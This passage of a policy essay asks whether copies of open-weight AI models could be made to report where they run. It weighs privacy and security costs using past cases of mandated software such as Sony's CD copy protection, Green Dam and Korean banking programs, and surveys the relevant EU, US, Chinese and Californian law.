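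1. A copy of a model either needs somebody's continuing permission to run, or it does not.
2. If it does not, its user can run it without reporting.
3. If it does, the developer can count it, but the model is no longer openly released.
4. Therefore no developer can release a model openly and also make every copy report.

The second premise is hard to dispute because it follows from the user's control of the runtime. It holds even for a model that contacts a server through its tools, as Qwen3.8 tried to do in Cohere's test, because the user can block the connection. If the model then stopped answering, it would be a model that needs permission.

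People disagree about the third premise, largely because "open" has several meanings. An encrypted file is not an open-weight release in the usual sense, since the public can download the file but not usable weights. Cheng states in slides that "open" in OML means open-access rather than open-weight. Cheng objects to services such as ChatGPT because their providers can see customers' data, close accounts or quietly substitute a weaker model. A protected model on the user's own machine would address the first and last of these problems, because the prompts stay on that machine and the file does not change. To guard against arbitrary refusals, Cheng suggests putting the rules for granting permission into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can audit.

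This could be open enough for a clinic that only wants to keep patient records in the building. It would not satisfy the signatories of Microsoft's open letter, because every copy would depend on one provider. An order like the one Anthropic received or a server fault like Microsoft's in 2007 could stop copies from working. Users could no longer fine-tune, merge or compress the weights as they liked, and researchers could not examine them directly.

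So the argument holds if openness includes the freedom to alter a model and to keep using it whatever its developer does. If openness only means that anyone may run the model privately on their own machine, premise three fails, and an open release could be made to report, at least on suitable hardware. Even then, the developer's count would cover only protected copies. If somebody obtained the decrypted weights, copies made from them would not report, just as ordinary downloads don't.

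### Releases that are partly open

A developer might try to combine reporting with open release by publishing an encrypted model now and the key six months later, to give defenders a head start. During the wait, only approved users would have the key, and the server would record who they were. Afterwards, the model would be an ordinary open release with no reporting. If people used it evenly over two years, the record would cover at most a quarter of the use, all of it by users the developer had already approved.

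Z.AI got much the same result without encryption when it released GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An encrypted early release would add little beyond letting approved users run the model on their own machines during the wait and letting everyone else finish a large download before the key appeared. It would also be riskier, because a leak of the 32-byte key would release the model immediately and permanently, while a developer that has not published the file can still change its mind after a worrying test result.

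Another compromise is to encrypt only part of the model. CryptoTensors allows this, and encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an eight-billion-weight model slowed saving by only about 5%. Cheng similarly hopes to protect a large model by controlling a very small part of the calculation. Researchers could then study most of the weights, while the complete model would still need a key. But Zhu and colleagues chose the encrypted tensors at random and measured only time and memory. They did not test how well the model would work without those tensors or how hard it would be to replace them, both of which determine how useful the protection is.

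Cheng also suggests a much more limited use for protected models. The owner would serve customers through an ordinary API and also publish a protected copy. A customer who suspected the owner of substituting a worse model could run the protected copy and compare the answers. This could help keep the owner honest, but most of the use would happen on the owner's servers, where requests can be counted anyway.

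Approved hardware is the most promising compromise, particularly for the largest models. Few people can run a trillion-weight model at home, so limiting it to data-centre GPUs with attestation would exclude fewer users than the same limit on a small model. The developer could give a free key to anyone with a suitable machine, without asking questions, and count the keys. Users would then depend on the developer's promise to keep issuing them.

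The value of such a count would depend on who runs the machines. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules while a model is in use, and found fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. The ratings cover large commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use of open weights as a gap. The ratings also hold only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A second person checked seven of the ratings, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. Individual scores are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is unlikely to depend on them.

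A developer that released a large model only for approved hardware could therefore expect a fairly good count of the copies run by hosting companies. But it would compete with models that anyone can run on any chip, alter freely and keep using if the developer goes out of business. A hosting company choosing between two models of similar quality has little reason to pick the one that can stop working, so the developer's count would be accurate but include rather few copies.

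## What would compulsory reporting cost in privacy and security?

Even a count that covers only cooperative hosting companies records who runs which model. Compulsory reporting would collect the same information from hospitals, newsrooms and homes, while people with something to hide would be the most likely to avoid it. The privacy and security risks would therefore fall mainly on everyone else. Some of these risks come from the information in the reports, and others from the software that sends them.

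### What a small report gives away

Every report reveals a time and a network address. The address usually shows the sender's internet provider and rough location, and it can identify a large organisation, which often has addresses registered in its own name. The message must also identify the model and distinguish one machine from another to be useful as a report on copies.

Apple collected less than this and still alarmed its users. When somebody opened an app on a Mac in 2020, the Mac would often ask an Apple server whether the developer's certificate was still valid. The certificate shows who made a program, and Apple can cancel it if the developer breaks its rules. The request did not include the user's name or the device's identity, but it did include the certificate's serial number and was sent unencrypted, according to CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP disaster*. Apple, the user's internet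 provider or anybody else who could intercept the traffic could therefore work out over time which developers' apps a person opened and when.

iPhone in Canada's *Privacy Concerns Emerge Following Apple OCSP Server Outage* reproduces part of an essay in which the security researcher Jeffrey Paul argued that Apple could tell when people were at home, when they were at work, and when they opened the anonymous Tor Browser in a hotel in another city. He went too far on one point. According to The Next Web's *Apple defends the role of Gatekeeper after Mac app opening issue*, the developer Jacopo Jannone explained that Macs did not send a unique code for the app at every launch, as Paul had claimed. The certificate identifies only the developer. For a developer with a single well-known app, though, that is nearly the same thing.

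According to MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020), Apple said it had never combined these checks with information about its users and had now stopped logging network addresses. Paul argued about what Apple could learn, and he did not show that it had misused anything. But Apple had evidently been keeping the addresses, and Mac owners had no way to see this. People required to report on their models would likewise have to take the recipient's word for what it stored.

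Reports from model software can be much more detailed. The sample report in vLLM's *Usage stats* includes the machine's exact operating system build, its memory to the byte and a timestamp equivalent to 22:02:53 UTC on 28 March 2024. Although vLLM generates a new random identifier at every start, a rare combination of hardware and settings might let the recipient recognise the same machine across reports.

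The model's name, which vLLM leaves out, may be the most revealing item. Most models on Hugging Face have few downloads, so a report that names one of them probably comes from a small group of people. If a company keeps a derivative to itself, a report that names it can only come from that company.

Over several months, a register of such reports would reveal a lot about an organisation without containing any prompts. No such register exists, so these examples are hypothetical. If a hospital started running a model fine-tuned to read scans for one rare cancer, the register would suggest that the hospital treats or studies that disease, perhaps before it has announced a trial. A newspaper that loaded a Persian transcription model on ten machines in one week would probably have many Persian recordings to transcribe, and a government with access to the register might guess whose they were. A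 rival could see how fast a company was adding servers and which base model it had chosen for an unreleased product. In Cursor's case, outsiders learned the base model only after the launch. For a ministry or an army, the number of machines alone would be sensitive.

It also matters who receives the reports. If copies had to report to their developer, American hospitals and agencies that use Chinese models would be reporting to companies in China. A national register would avoid that, but it would give the government a list of the models that journalists in its country run. Whoever kept the records, others could demand them, as Denuvo demanded records from Discord, Reddit and Valve to find one cracker.

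The list a developer needs to warn people about a flaw could also be stolen. It would be very useful to an intruder, because it identifies the organisations that still have the flaw and gives their network addresses.

### Software that people could not easily refuse

Somebody also has to write the program that sends the reports and get it onto machines whose owners may not want it. Companies and governments have done this several times in other fields, and security researchers have analyzed some of those programs.

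In 2005 Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed copy protection when a customer put them into a Windows PC. It used two systems from outside suppliers, XCP on more than 4.7 million discs and MediaMax on over 20 million, according to Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. Whenever a customer inserted a disc, the player program contacted a server to fetch pictures or advertisements, and the request included a code for the album. The server could then log the album, the network address, and the date and time. A model developer might want the same report, with the model in place of the album.

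Nobody had told customers that the software contacted Sony. Mark Russinovich, the engineer who exposed XCP on 31 October 2005, wrote in Microsoft's *More on Sony* that the licence did not mention the contact and that Sony executives were denying it.

The security problems were worse. XCP came with a rootkit, a program that hides files and running software from the computer's owner. Other programs could use it to hide too, and at least two Trojan horses did. MediaMax copied almost 12 megabytes of files to the PC before it showed the licence agreement, and left software there even if the customer refused. Halderman and Felten found that the uninstallers Sony BMG later offered for both systems opened serious security holes. An early patch for MediaMax could trigger the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

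Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and faced lawsuits and government investigations. In a settlement with the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, it agreed to repay customers up to $150 each for computer repairs. It also owed California $750,000 in penalties and costs, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*.

Halderman and Felten attribute much of this to incentives. The suppliers were start-ups that had little reputation to lose and gained by getting their software onto as many PCs as possible. The record company had far more at stake but probably did not know exactly what it was buying. A model developer that hired a specialist to build its reporting code could end up in the same position.

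Four years later, China's government ordered that every PC sold in the country from 1 July 2009 come with Green Dam, a filter against pornography that also blocked political and religious material and could report what it blocked to the authorities. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) tested it for less than 12 hours for *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* and found that any website a user visited could take control of the PC. The makers released a corrected version within days, but Wolchok and colleagues needed just over an hour to find another flaw with the same effect. They also found that removing the program left some logs of the user's activity behind.

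The government postponed the order on 30 June, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*. In August the minister responsible said that private buyers could choose whether to install the filter, but schools and internet cafes would still have to, as Interfax's *Mass installation of China's Green Dam Internet filter not mandatory* (2009) reports. By October some schools and cafes did not have the filter or had removed it, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009). Wolchok and colleagues demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not report a real attack. The mandate may have collapsed too quickly for attackers to cause harm.

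Foreign companies in China are less free to refuse their tax software. They must handle value-added tax through one of two authorised suppliers, Baiwang and Aisino, according to the FBI's *Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software Contains Malware, Enabling Backdoor Access* (2020). In April 2020 the security company Trustwave searched the network of a technology company that had recently opened offices in China. A local bank had required the company to install Aisino's program. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* reports that the program paid taxes as advertised, but two hours after installation it silently fetched a second program, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy. This second program gave an unknown outsider full control of the PC and kept running after the tax software was removed.

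Trustwave, which sells this kind of investigation, could not say who was behind GoldenSpy, whether Aisino knew, or how many companies had it. The FBI's alert independently supports the story, describing a backdoor that employees of an American pharmaceutical company found in the other supplier's software in April 2019. The FBI did not know how many victims there were either. Within days of Trustwave's publication, an uninstaller appeared that removed every trace of GoldenSpy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI/CISA Warn US Firms of State-Mandated Tax Malware*.

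In June 2017, hackers attached the NotPetya malware to an update of the Ukrainian tax and accounting program M.E.Doc, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House put the cost of the damage in the billions of dollars, according to Dark Reading's *White House*.

### South Korea's banking programs

South Korea offers the best evidence on compulsory software that stays in place. From the late 1990s, the law required special security programs for online banking. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, surveyed people who also banked abroad, found that the Korean system was significantly harder to use, and called it a lesson in "how not to regulate security". The law no longer requires the programs, but most big banks do. When a customer opens the bank's website, the page checks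 whether the programs are running and, if not, sends the customer to a page that installs them. Once installed, the programs start with the PC and run all day.

*Too Much of a Good Thing*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Yun, Jeong and colleagues, examined seven of these programs from the country's largest banks. The researchers observed how each program behaved, studied its code and fed it malformed input to see whether it would crash, and they found 19 vulnerabilities. Programs meant to stop criminals from recording keystrokes could record keystrokes themselves. One vulnerability would have let a malicious website run its own software on the PC. Three programs disclosed the customer's legal name to websites, even in the browser's private mode.

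The programs also changed which websites a PC would trust. Each one installed a master certificate that let its maker vouch for any site, and five of the seven left the certificate behind when the customer removed the program. In one case, Yun and colleagues obtained the certificate's secret key and used it to issue a valid-looking certificate for Google. Anyone else with that key could have impersonated websites to every customer who had ever installed the program.

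A type of program that banks use to spot suspicious transactions does almost exactly what a register of model copies would require. It collects the network addresses, hardware serial numbers and various settings of the PC it runs on, and sends them to its maker. The maker encrypts this data so that only the maker should be able to read it, but Yun and colleagues found that outsiders could too. Thirteen of the 17 largest banks required a program with these abilities.

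Few customers knew any of this. Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people whose ages and sexes matched those of South Korea's internet users. Of the 378 who banked online, 368 (97%) had installed such programs and the other 10 were unsure. About 59% of all respondents did not understand what the programs did, only 15% knew that they ran all the time, and nobody mentioned the data collection.

Since people often misremember what is on their computers, the researchers also checked 48 PCs directly. All but two had at least one of the programs. The average was nine, and one PC had 24. On 27 of the PCs, they found versions from 2022 or earlier. The sample seems to have been mostly male students and recent graduates (44 were in their twenties), recruited through the researchers' own institution and social networks. These volunteers are probably better than most people at looking after a PC, so the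 national figures could be worse.

Old versions persist because banks, not the makers, distribute the programs. Yun and colleagues found nine institutions offering versions of one program with release dates ranging from February 2019 to August 2023. Repairing a program often requires changes to each bank's website too, and banks hesitate to change a system that works. The makers have since dealt with all 19 vulnerabilities, but in many cases they restricted access to the faulty part instead of repairing it. One maker's first attempt stopped the researchers' demonstration but would not have stopped an attacker.

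Attackers exploited this kind of software before the researchers did. SC Media's *Websites requiring security software downloads opened door to supply chain attack* reports that the security company ESET accused North Korea's Lazarus group of using Korean sites that require such software to spread malware to their visitors. Yun and colleagues write that North Korean attacks in 2023 compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers, but the second figure looks like a misreading. According to Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking*, South Korea's intelligence service estimated that more than 10 million PCs had the vulnerable program installed, not that hackers had entered that many.

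### How much of this applies to models

A routine that reports on a model needs far fewer powers than these programs had. It doesn't have to watch the keyboard or filter web pages, and a few lines of code in an open-source runtime can send a message without endangering anybody, as vLLM's do. But a user can delete those lines. To make the report compulsory, somebody has to hide the routine, protect it from the machine's owner, or move it where the owner cannot reach it. XCP's maker hid its software, and the Trojan horses exploited the concealment.

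Compulsion also removes one reason for developers to fix flaws. Yun and colleagues suggest that the Korean flaws persisted partly because customers had to have the programs. People who distrust one runtime can normally switch to another. If the law or a licence allowed only approved runtimes, a flaw in the reporting code would be on every machine, and users could not switch to a runtime without it.

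These cases are a biased sample, since people rarely write conference papers about compulsory software that works. Windows activation reached far more PCs than any of them, and the dispute over Windows Genuine Advantage's daily contact was about disclosure, not break-ins. However, Microsoft was adding a check to an operating system that it already maintained and that customers had chosen. Yun and colleagues note in their slides that governments elsewhere eventually withdrew the security software they had mandated, or others blocked it. So the only national scheme in this record that lasted is the one with the 19 vulnerabilities.

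### Working offline, and servers that fail or close

In its alert about the tax software, the FBI advised companies to keep critical information on air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection, where possible. A model that must report to a server cannot run on such a system, so an organisation following this advice would have to either connect the system or do without the model.

Some software makers accept manual reports instead. HashiCorp collects usage figures from business customers of Vault, its program for storing passwords and keys. Customers who disable automatic reporting submit the figures manually, according to HashiCorp's *Anonymous product usage reporting*. This suits companies that have a licence to renew and a supplier who knows their name, but someone who has downloaded a weight file has neither.

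Reporting also makes a local program depend on a distant server. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, the server that checked certificates failed, leaving many people unable to open their everyday apps for several hours, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). CryptoHack explains that Macs skip the check when they cannot reach the server, so that apps can open offline. That day the server was probably overloaded but still responding a little, so the Macs kept waiting for it. People who disconnected from the internet could work normally.

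If a model could run without completing a compulsory report, people could avoid reporting. As CryptoHack points out, anyone who controls the network can block the connection and carry on, a drawback that Windows validation also had. If the model refused to run without an answer from the developer's server, a hospital's copy would stop working whenever that server went down.

A server that works 99.9% of the time is still unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. A company that uses five models from five developers, each with a server that reliable, would find at least one model unavailable for about 44 hours a year if the failures were unrelated. A grace period like the 14 days that 2K allows for its games would cover almost all of those hours. But if a developer lost interest or went bankrupt and closed its server for good, every copy that followed the rules would stop two weeks later.

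A developer could promise to release its users from the check in that event. Apple's experience suggests caution about such promises, even when a company has the resources to keep them. In November 2020 Apple said it would let users opt out of its online checks within the next year. The Eclectic Light Company reported in March 2023 that the option had still not appeared. The current version of Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* repeats the assurance about network addresses but no longer lists an opt-out among Apple's plans.

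### Reports that reveal less

Advocates of reporting can fairly answer that careless design caused most of this, and that a count needs very little information. Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, has a good working example. Its developers used to estimate the number of installations from the network addresses that asked for updates. That method is crude, because four computers behind one home router look like one, while a laptop that moves between home, office and cafe looks like three. An earlier proposal would have given each computer a unique random identifier, as the rival system openSUSE does. Fedora's *DNF Better Counting* (2019) replaced that proposal with a design that has no identifier:

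1. Each computer already contacts a central Fedora server from time to time to find out where it can download updates.
2. Once a week, at a partly random time, the computer adds a number from 1 to 4 to one of these requests. The number gives the age of the installation: 1 for the first week, 2 for weeks two to four, 3 for weeks five to 24, and 4 for anything older.
3. Fedora adds up the numbered requests for the week. Since each computer sends one, the total is roughly the number of computers in use.

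The age groups let Fedora separate lasting installations from test machines that somebody sets up and deletes the same day. But Fedora cannot use them to follow a computer over time, because nothing connects a "4" this week to a "4" last week. A contributor to the forum thread *Opt-out countme is anything but easy* confirmed that the message has no unique ID. Users can turn the count off by changing a setting, though the thread's title is a complaint that this takes too much effort.

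Even an anonymous report comes from a network address, so the promise in Fedora's *Node counting* that the infrastructure collects no personal data depends partly on how Fedora treats its server logs. Anonymous reports are also hard to verify. Red Hat's *Unexpected sys_age = -1 in count me stats* describes many database entries with an age of −1, which no computer should send. Without identifiers, nobody can trace those entries to the computers that sent them, and anyone could inflate a model's numbers by sending repeated reports.

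Fedora's approach would work less well for counting models, because the count would need each model's name. Fedora has a few current versions with many users each, whereas the name of a rarely used model could identify the sender by itself. The usual remedy is k-anonymity, which Red Hat (2024) defines as requiring that any attributes that might identify a person apply to at least k people in the data. With k set at 50, the register would leave out every model that fewer than 50 machines had reported. That would protect the hospital with its cancer model, but it would also leave out a private derivative that somebody had trained to write malware, which is the sort of model investigators care about.

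Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. A procedure satisfies it if the result would not change noticeably when any one person's data were missing. One way to achieve this is to have each machine add noise before it sends anything. Suppose the question is whether a machine runs a certain model. The machine answers truthfully half of the time, and the other half it says yes or no at random. If x is the true share of machines with the model, the share that say yes is

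y = ½x + ¼, so x = 2y − ½.

If 10,000 of a million machines run the model, about 25.5% of all the machines report yes. The recipient can estimate the true number with a typical error of about 870, or 9%. A single yes reveals almost nothing, because only about 3% of the machines that report yes have the model. For a model with 200 copies, the error is more than four times the true number. The method therefore works well for popular models but is useless for rare ones. Finding one hidden copy would require detecting the effect of a single machine's data, which differential privacy prevents by design.

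An operator could instead collect accurate reports and add noise only to the totals it publishes, which would make those totals much more precise. But the operator would then hold the full register, which could be stolen or subject to legal demands, and data protection law might limit what it could keep.

Opt-in reporting avoids nearly all of the privacy objections because the people who report have agreed to it. It also needs no hidden or tamper-resistant software, but its records cover only volunteers. The table compares these designs against the main benefits advocates hope to get from reports.

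| Purpose | Compulsory report with a fixed machine identifier | Anonymous weekly count | Opt-in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many copies are running | Good, except for hidden and offline copies | Nearly as good for popular models, poor for rare ones | Poor |
| Warn users about a flaw | Good | Possible, in the server's reply | Good for those who join |
| Check licence compliance | Mostly catches companies that would answer an email | No | No |
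| Find a copy that somebody is misusing | Careless users only | No | No |

The case for reporting is most urgent in the last row. Bengio and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Only a compulsory register with identifiers could help the police here. It would catch a few careless offenders, but the first prosecution would alert the others, and the register would also record everyone else who runs an image generator at home.

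Warning users about flaws may not require a register. CryptoHack suggests that Apple could send every Mac a list of cancelled certificates, so that each Mac could check its own apps without revealing them to Apple. This is practical because the list would be short. A list of model versions with known defects would probably be short too, and a runtime that downloaded it could alert the user to a faulty model without revealing to the developer who was running it. An air-gapped hospital could bring the list in on a disk.

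## Does any law require copies to be registered, or forbid it?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires released weights to report where they run, or requires anyone to register each copy. These laws put duties on the developer of a model or on a company that offers a service to the public. Other laws would restrict a reporting scheme, and a clause in a Californian act might forbid compulsory registration before download. A downloadable list of faulty models needs no new law, but compulsory reporting would, because few developers or users have a reason to set up reporting themselves.

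### What the European Union asks after a release

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July of that year, a provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

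This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission even if the weights are open, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Notification is the closest the EU comes to a register, but providers notify the Commission once per model, however many people run it.

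People who alter a model can become providers themselves. The Commission's rough test is whether the alteration took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor's Composer 2 would meet it, because Cursor says its own training took about three times as much computing as training the Kimi base did, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would then have a provider's duties in the EU for the changes it made. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less computing, and quantizing or merging a model takes hardly any, so most people who upload derivatives have no duties to the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now.

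A voluntary code of practice helps providers of systemic-risk models show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to monitor their models after release and lists eleven example methods, which they must consider but need not all adopt. The methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A developer of open weights can do these three things without receiving messages from any copy. The list also includes privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, but only the person running a downloaded model can do that.

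The code's security rules fit open weights, since signatories have to protect a model against theft only until its weights are available for download, when the developer loses control of them. Its rules on unacceptable risk fit less well, because the possible responses they list include withdrawing or recalling the model, and a developer of open weights could withdraw only its own download page. For open weights, the code therefore has most of its effect before release, when a developer can still follow its suggestion to hold back the weights at first.

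The Commission's guidelines would permit some registration but discourage most compulsory reporting. A developer can verify users before they download a model and keep the open-source exemption, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But if people must provide personal data to obtain or use the model, the Commission treats this like charging money, which ends the exemption. This rule does not apply if the data processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A report that helped the developer warn users about flaws might meet that condition, but one that checked licence compliance probably would not.

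Losing the exemption would mean more paperwork but not a ban. Investigators would most want to trace systemic-risk models, whose providers have no exemption to lose, so the guidelines give those providers no reason to avoid reporting.

### The United States and China

In August, Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) wrote that the Trump administration had reportedly exempted American companies' open-weight models from its new safety guidelines for frontier models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check how far the exemption goes. The review is supposed to be voluntary, though, and a voluntary review of new models would not amount to a duty to register copies.

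The Commerce Department's compulsory June 2026 order to Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as an export, and it worked because Anthropic could switch the models off. If people had already downloaded the model, the same order might have closed the download page, but it would not have stopped any existing copy. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, though only at the right chokepoints. The developer is a poor chokepoint after release because people can then copy the weights without going through it.

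China's draft export rules of 16 October 2026 list 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A Chinese developer may therefore have to register a release in advance, but neither article describes a requirement to track copies afterwards.

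China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to a register of use. Companies must file generative AI services with the internet regulator if they offer them to the public and the services could influence public opinion. Local offices have since begun to register applications built on models already on file. These records list public services and their operators. The rules don't cover companies that run an open model only for their own staff, or anyone abroad.

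Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests why the government may not feel it needs more. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to restrict open releases out of fear of dissidents, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China must already pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. He wrote in August, before the draft export rules, and expected officials to step in only if security risks they could not reduce outweighed the benefits of open models. He thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights. Doing so would control the release rather than the copies, much as other governments would have to.

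### A duty to send a signal, and an exemption from it

California has come closest to testing a legal requirement that freely copied software send a signal. Its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, concerns children's ages, not AI models. When somebody sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the main user's age or birth date and convert it into one of four age groups, from under 13 to 18 and over. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the age group, and the operating system must supply it.

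The signal is much less intrusive than a report on a copy would be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 1856* (2026) calls it non-identifying, and it goes to app stores and developers, not to the state. But the law required operating system makers to include code that many users might not want.

Makers of open-source systems objected. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the law suited a product like Windows or iOS, which has one company behind it, an account system and the means to provide the signal. Volunteers maintain many Linux systems, some of which have no central accounts, and these projects would have had to redesign their software. The law also seemed to make people responsible for the signal even if they had contributed only a component.

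The governor signed the legislature's amendment to the law on 10 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), someone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it is no longer considered an operating system provider. Slater reports that Colorado took a similar approach.

The exemption mattered partly because the state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A project that does not know how many people run its software could not estimate what it might owe. The developer of an open-weight model would face the same uncertainty under a law that set a penalty for each unreported copy.

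If a legislature copied this exemption into a reporting law for models, the law would exempt nearly everything it was meant to cover. Apache 2.0 allows copying, redistribution and modification, and so did Google's earlier Gemma terms, with conditions. Without the exemption, the law would require developers to keep a reporting routine working in copies that anyone may alter.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Alibaba and Google are not volunteer projects and could easily afford to write a reporting routine. A legislature might require large companies to include one even though users can remove it. Slater would answer that duties should depend on what a party knows and controls, which suggests placing them on hosting companies and makers of commercial applications rather than on whoever published the weights.

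### Marks in the output, and a limit on collecting data

California also has a law that applies to AI models directly, the *California AI Transparency Act*. Its definition of a hosting platform includes any website from which residents can download a generative model's weights. A 2026 amendment, SB 1000, enacted on 30 September, extended the Act from systems with over a million monthly users to any generative AI system that people in California can use. The text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces requires providers to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, where technically feasible. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier.

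Such a mark identifies the model behind a picture, but not where that model is running.

The Act's rule on licensees comes closer to a reporting requirement. It originally required a provider to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the marking function, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs asked for changes, arguing that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. In *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, Kühn (2026) replied that terminating a licence does not conflict with free-software principles. He is right that some well-known licences, such as the GPL, end when a user breaks their terms, but the Act would have ended a licence because of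 a state's rules about marks rather than the licence's own terms.

Under the final text, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end that licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If no report arrives, or the licensee has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. The text also releases providers from any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees. So California does require a report about a misused copy, but only from people, and only after the developer has learned of the copy.

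From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the marks. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post about a late draft of the bill, predicts that platforms will respond by filtering uploads, blocking Californian visitors, or requiring a declaration from everyone who uploads weights. That declaration would be a kind of registration, but of uploads rather than copies. The post also points out that no mark is hard to remove for a user who has the weights. It argues that either the wording on technical feasibility exempts open models entirely or publishing them in California becomes illegal, and the statute does not settle which.

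A less noticed clause might forbid registration. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, a provider may not make access to its system depend on a user giving personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The Act's definition of personal information comes from California's main privacy law and includes email addresses, network addresses and other online identifiers. Its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text. Read literally, the clause would stop a developer from requiring a name and email address before a download, or from making a model work only if it sends identifying reports.

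The literal reading may be too broad, because it would also seem to forbid the accounts that many chatbots require. The clause is in a section about the free tool for checking marks, so a court might apply it only to that tool. Until a court does, a developer with a gated model in California has some reason to worry.

### Reading data from somebody's device

European privacy law raises a more settled obstacle. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires a user's informed consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary to transmit a message or to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. A reporting routine that reads a machine identifier, or the name of the model on the disk, and sends it to a server would normally need consent, because the model can give the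 user the answer they asked for without the report.

This rule protects the device, so it applies whether or not the information is personal data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the Planet49 case of 2019. Even an anonymous weekly count like Fedora's could fall under it. If the report does contain personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as well. The court has held that a network address can be personal data when the recipient has legal means of identifying the person behind it.

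In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the consent rule for some purposes, including the security of a service that the user has requested. A register of copies might not qualify. A developer acting alone would therefore have trouble making reports compulsory in Europe, because consent that people cannot refuse may well be invalid.

A government has more room, because Article 15 of the directive lets member states restrict these rights by law for purposes such as public security and fighting crime, if the measure is necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice applies this test strictly to records of entire populations. In 2014 it struck down another directive that required telecoms companies to keep data on everybody's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to any crime. The court has since become more flexible about network addresses,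 and in 2024 it let France use them to pursue illegal file sharing, with safeguards. A register of every open model in every home would look more like the data retention that the court rejected. A register limited to companies that host the most capable models would be much more likely to pass the test.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law requiring copies to be registered would raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to Vagle (2026), *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, American courts have treated computer code as speech in several cases, but it is unclear whether weights are speech too. Programmers read and discuss source code, whereas hardly anybody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Vagle still thinks any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections.

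If weights are speech, a rule that people must register before downloading them would be open to a First Amendment challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The court held that people should not have to make an official request to receive such material. A rule that Americans must identify themselves to the government before downloading a Chinese model would raise a similar problem. *Lamont* doesn't settle the question, though, because in 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that makes visitors to pornographic websites prove their age. Some identity checks are therefore lawful even where the material is protected speech for adults.

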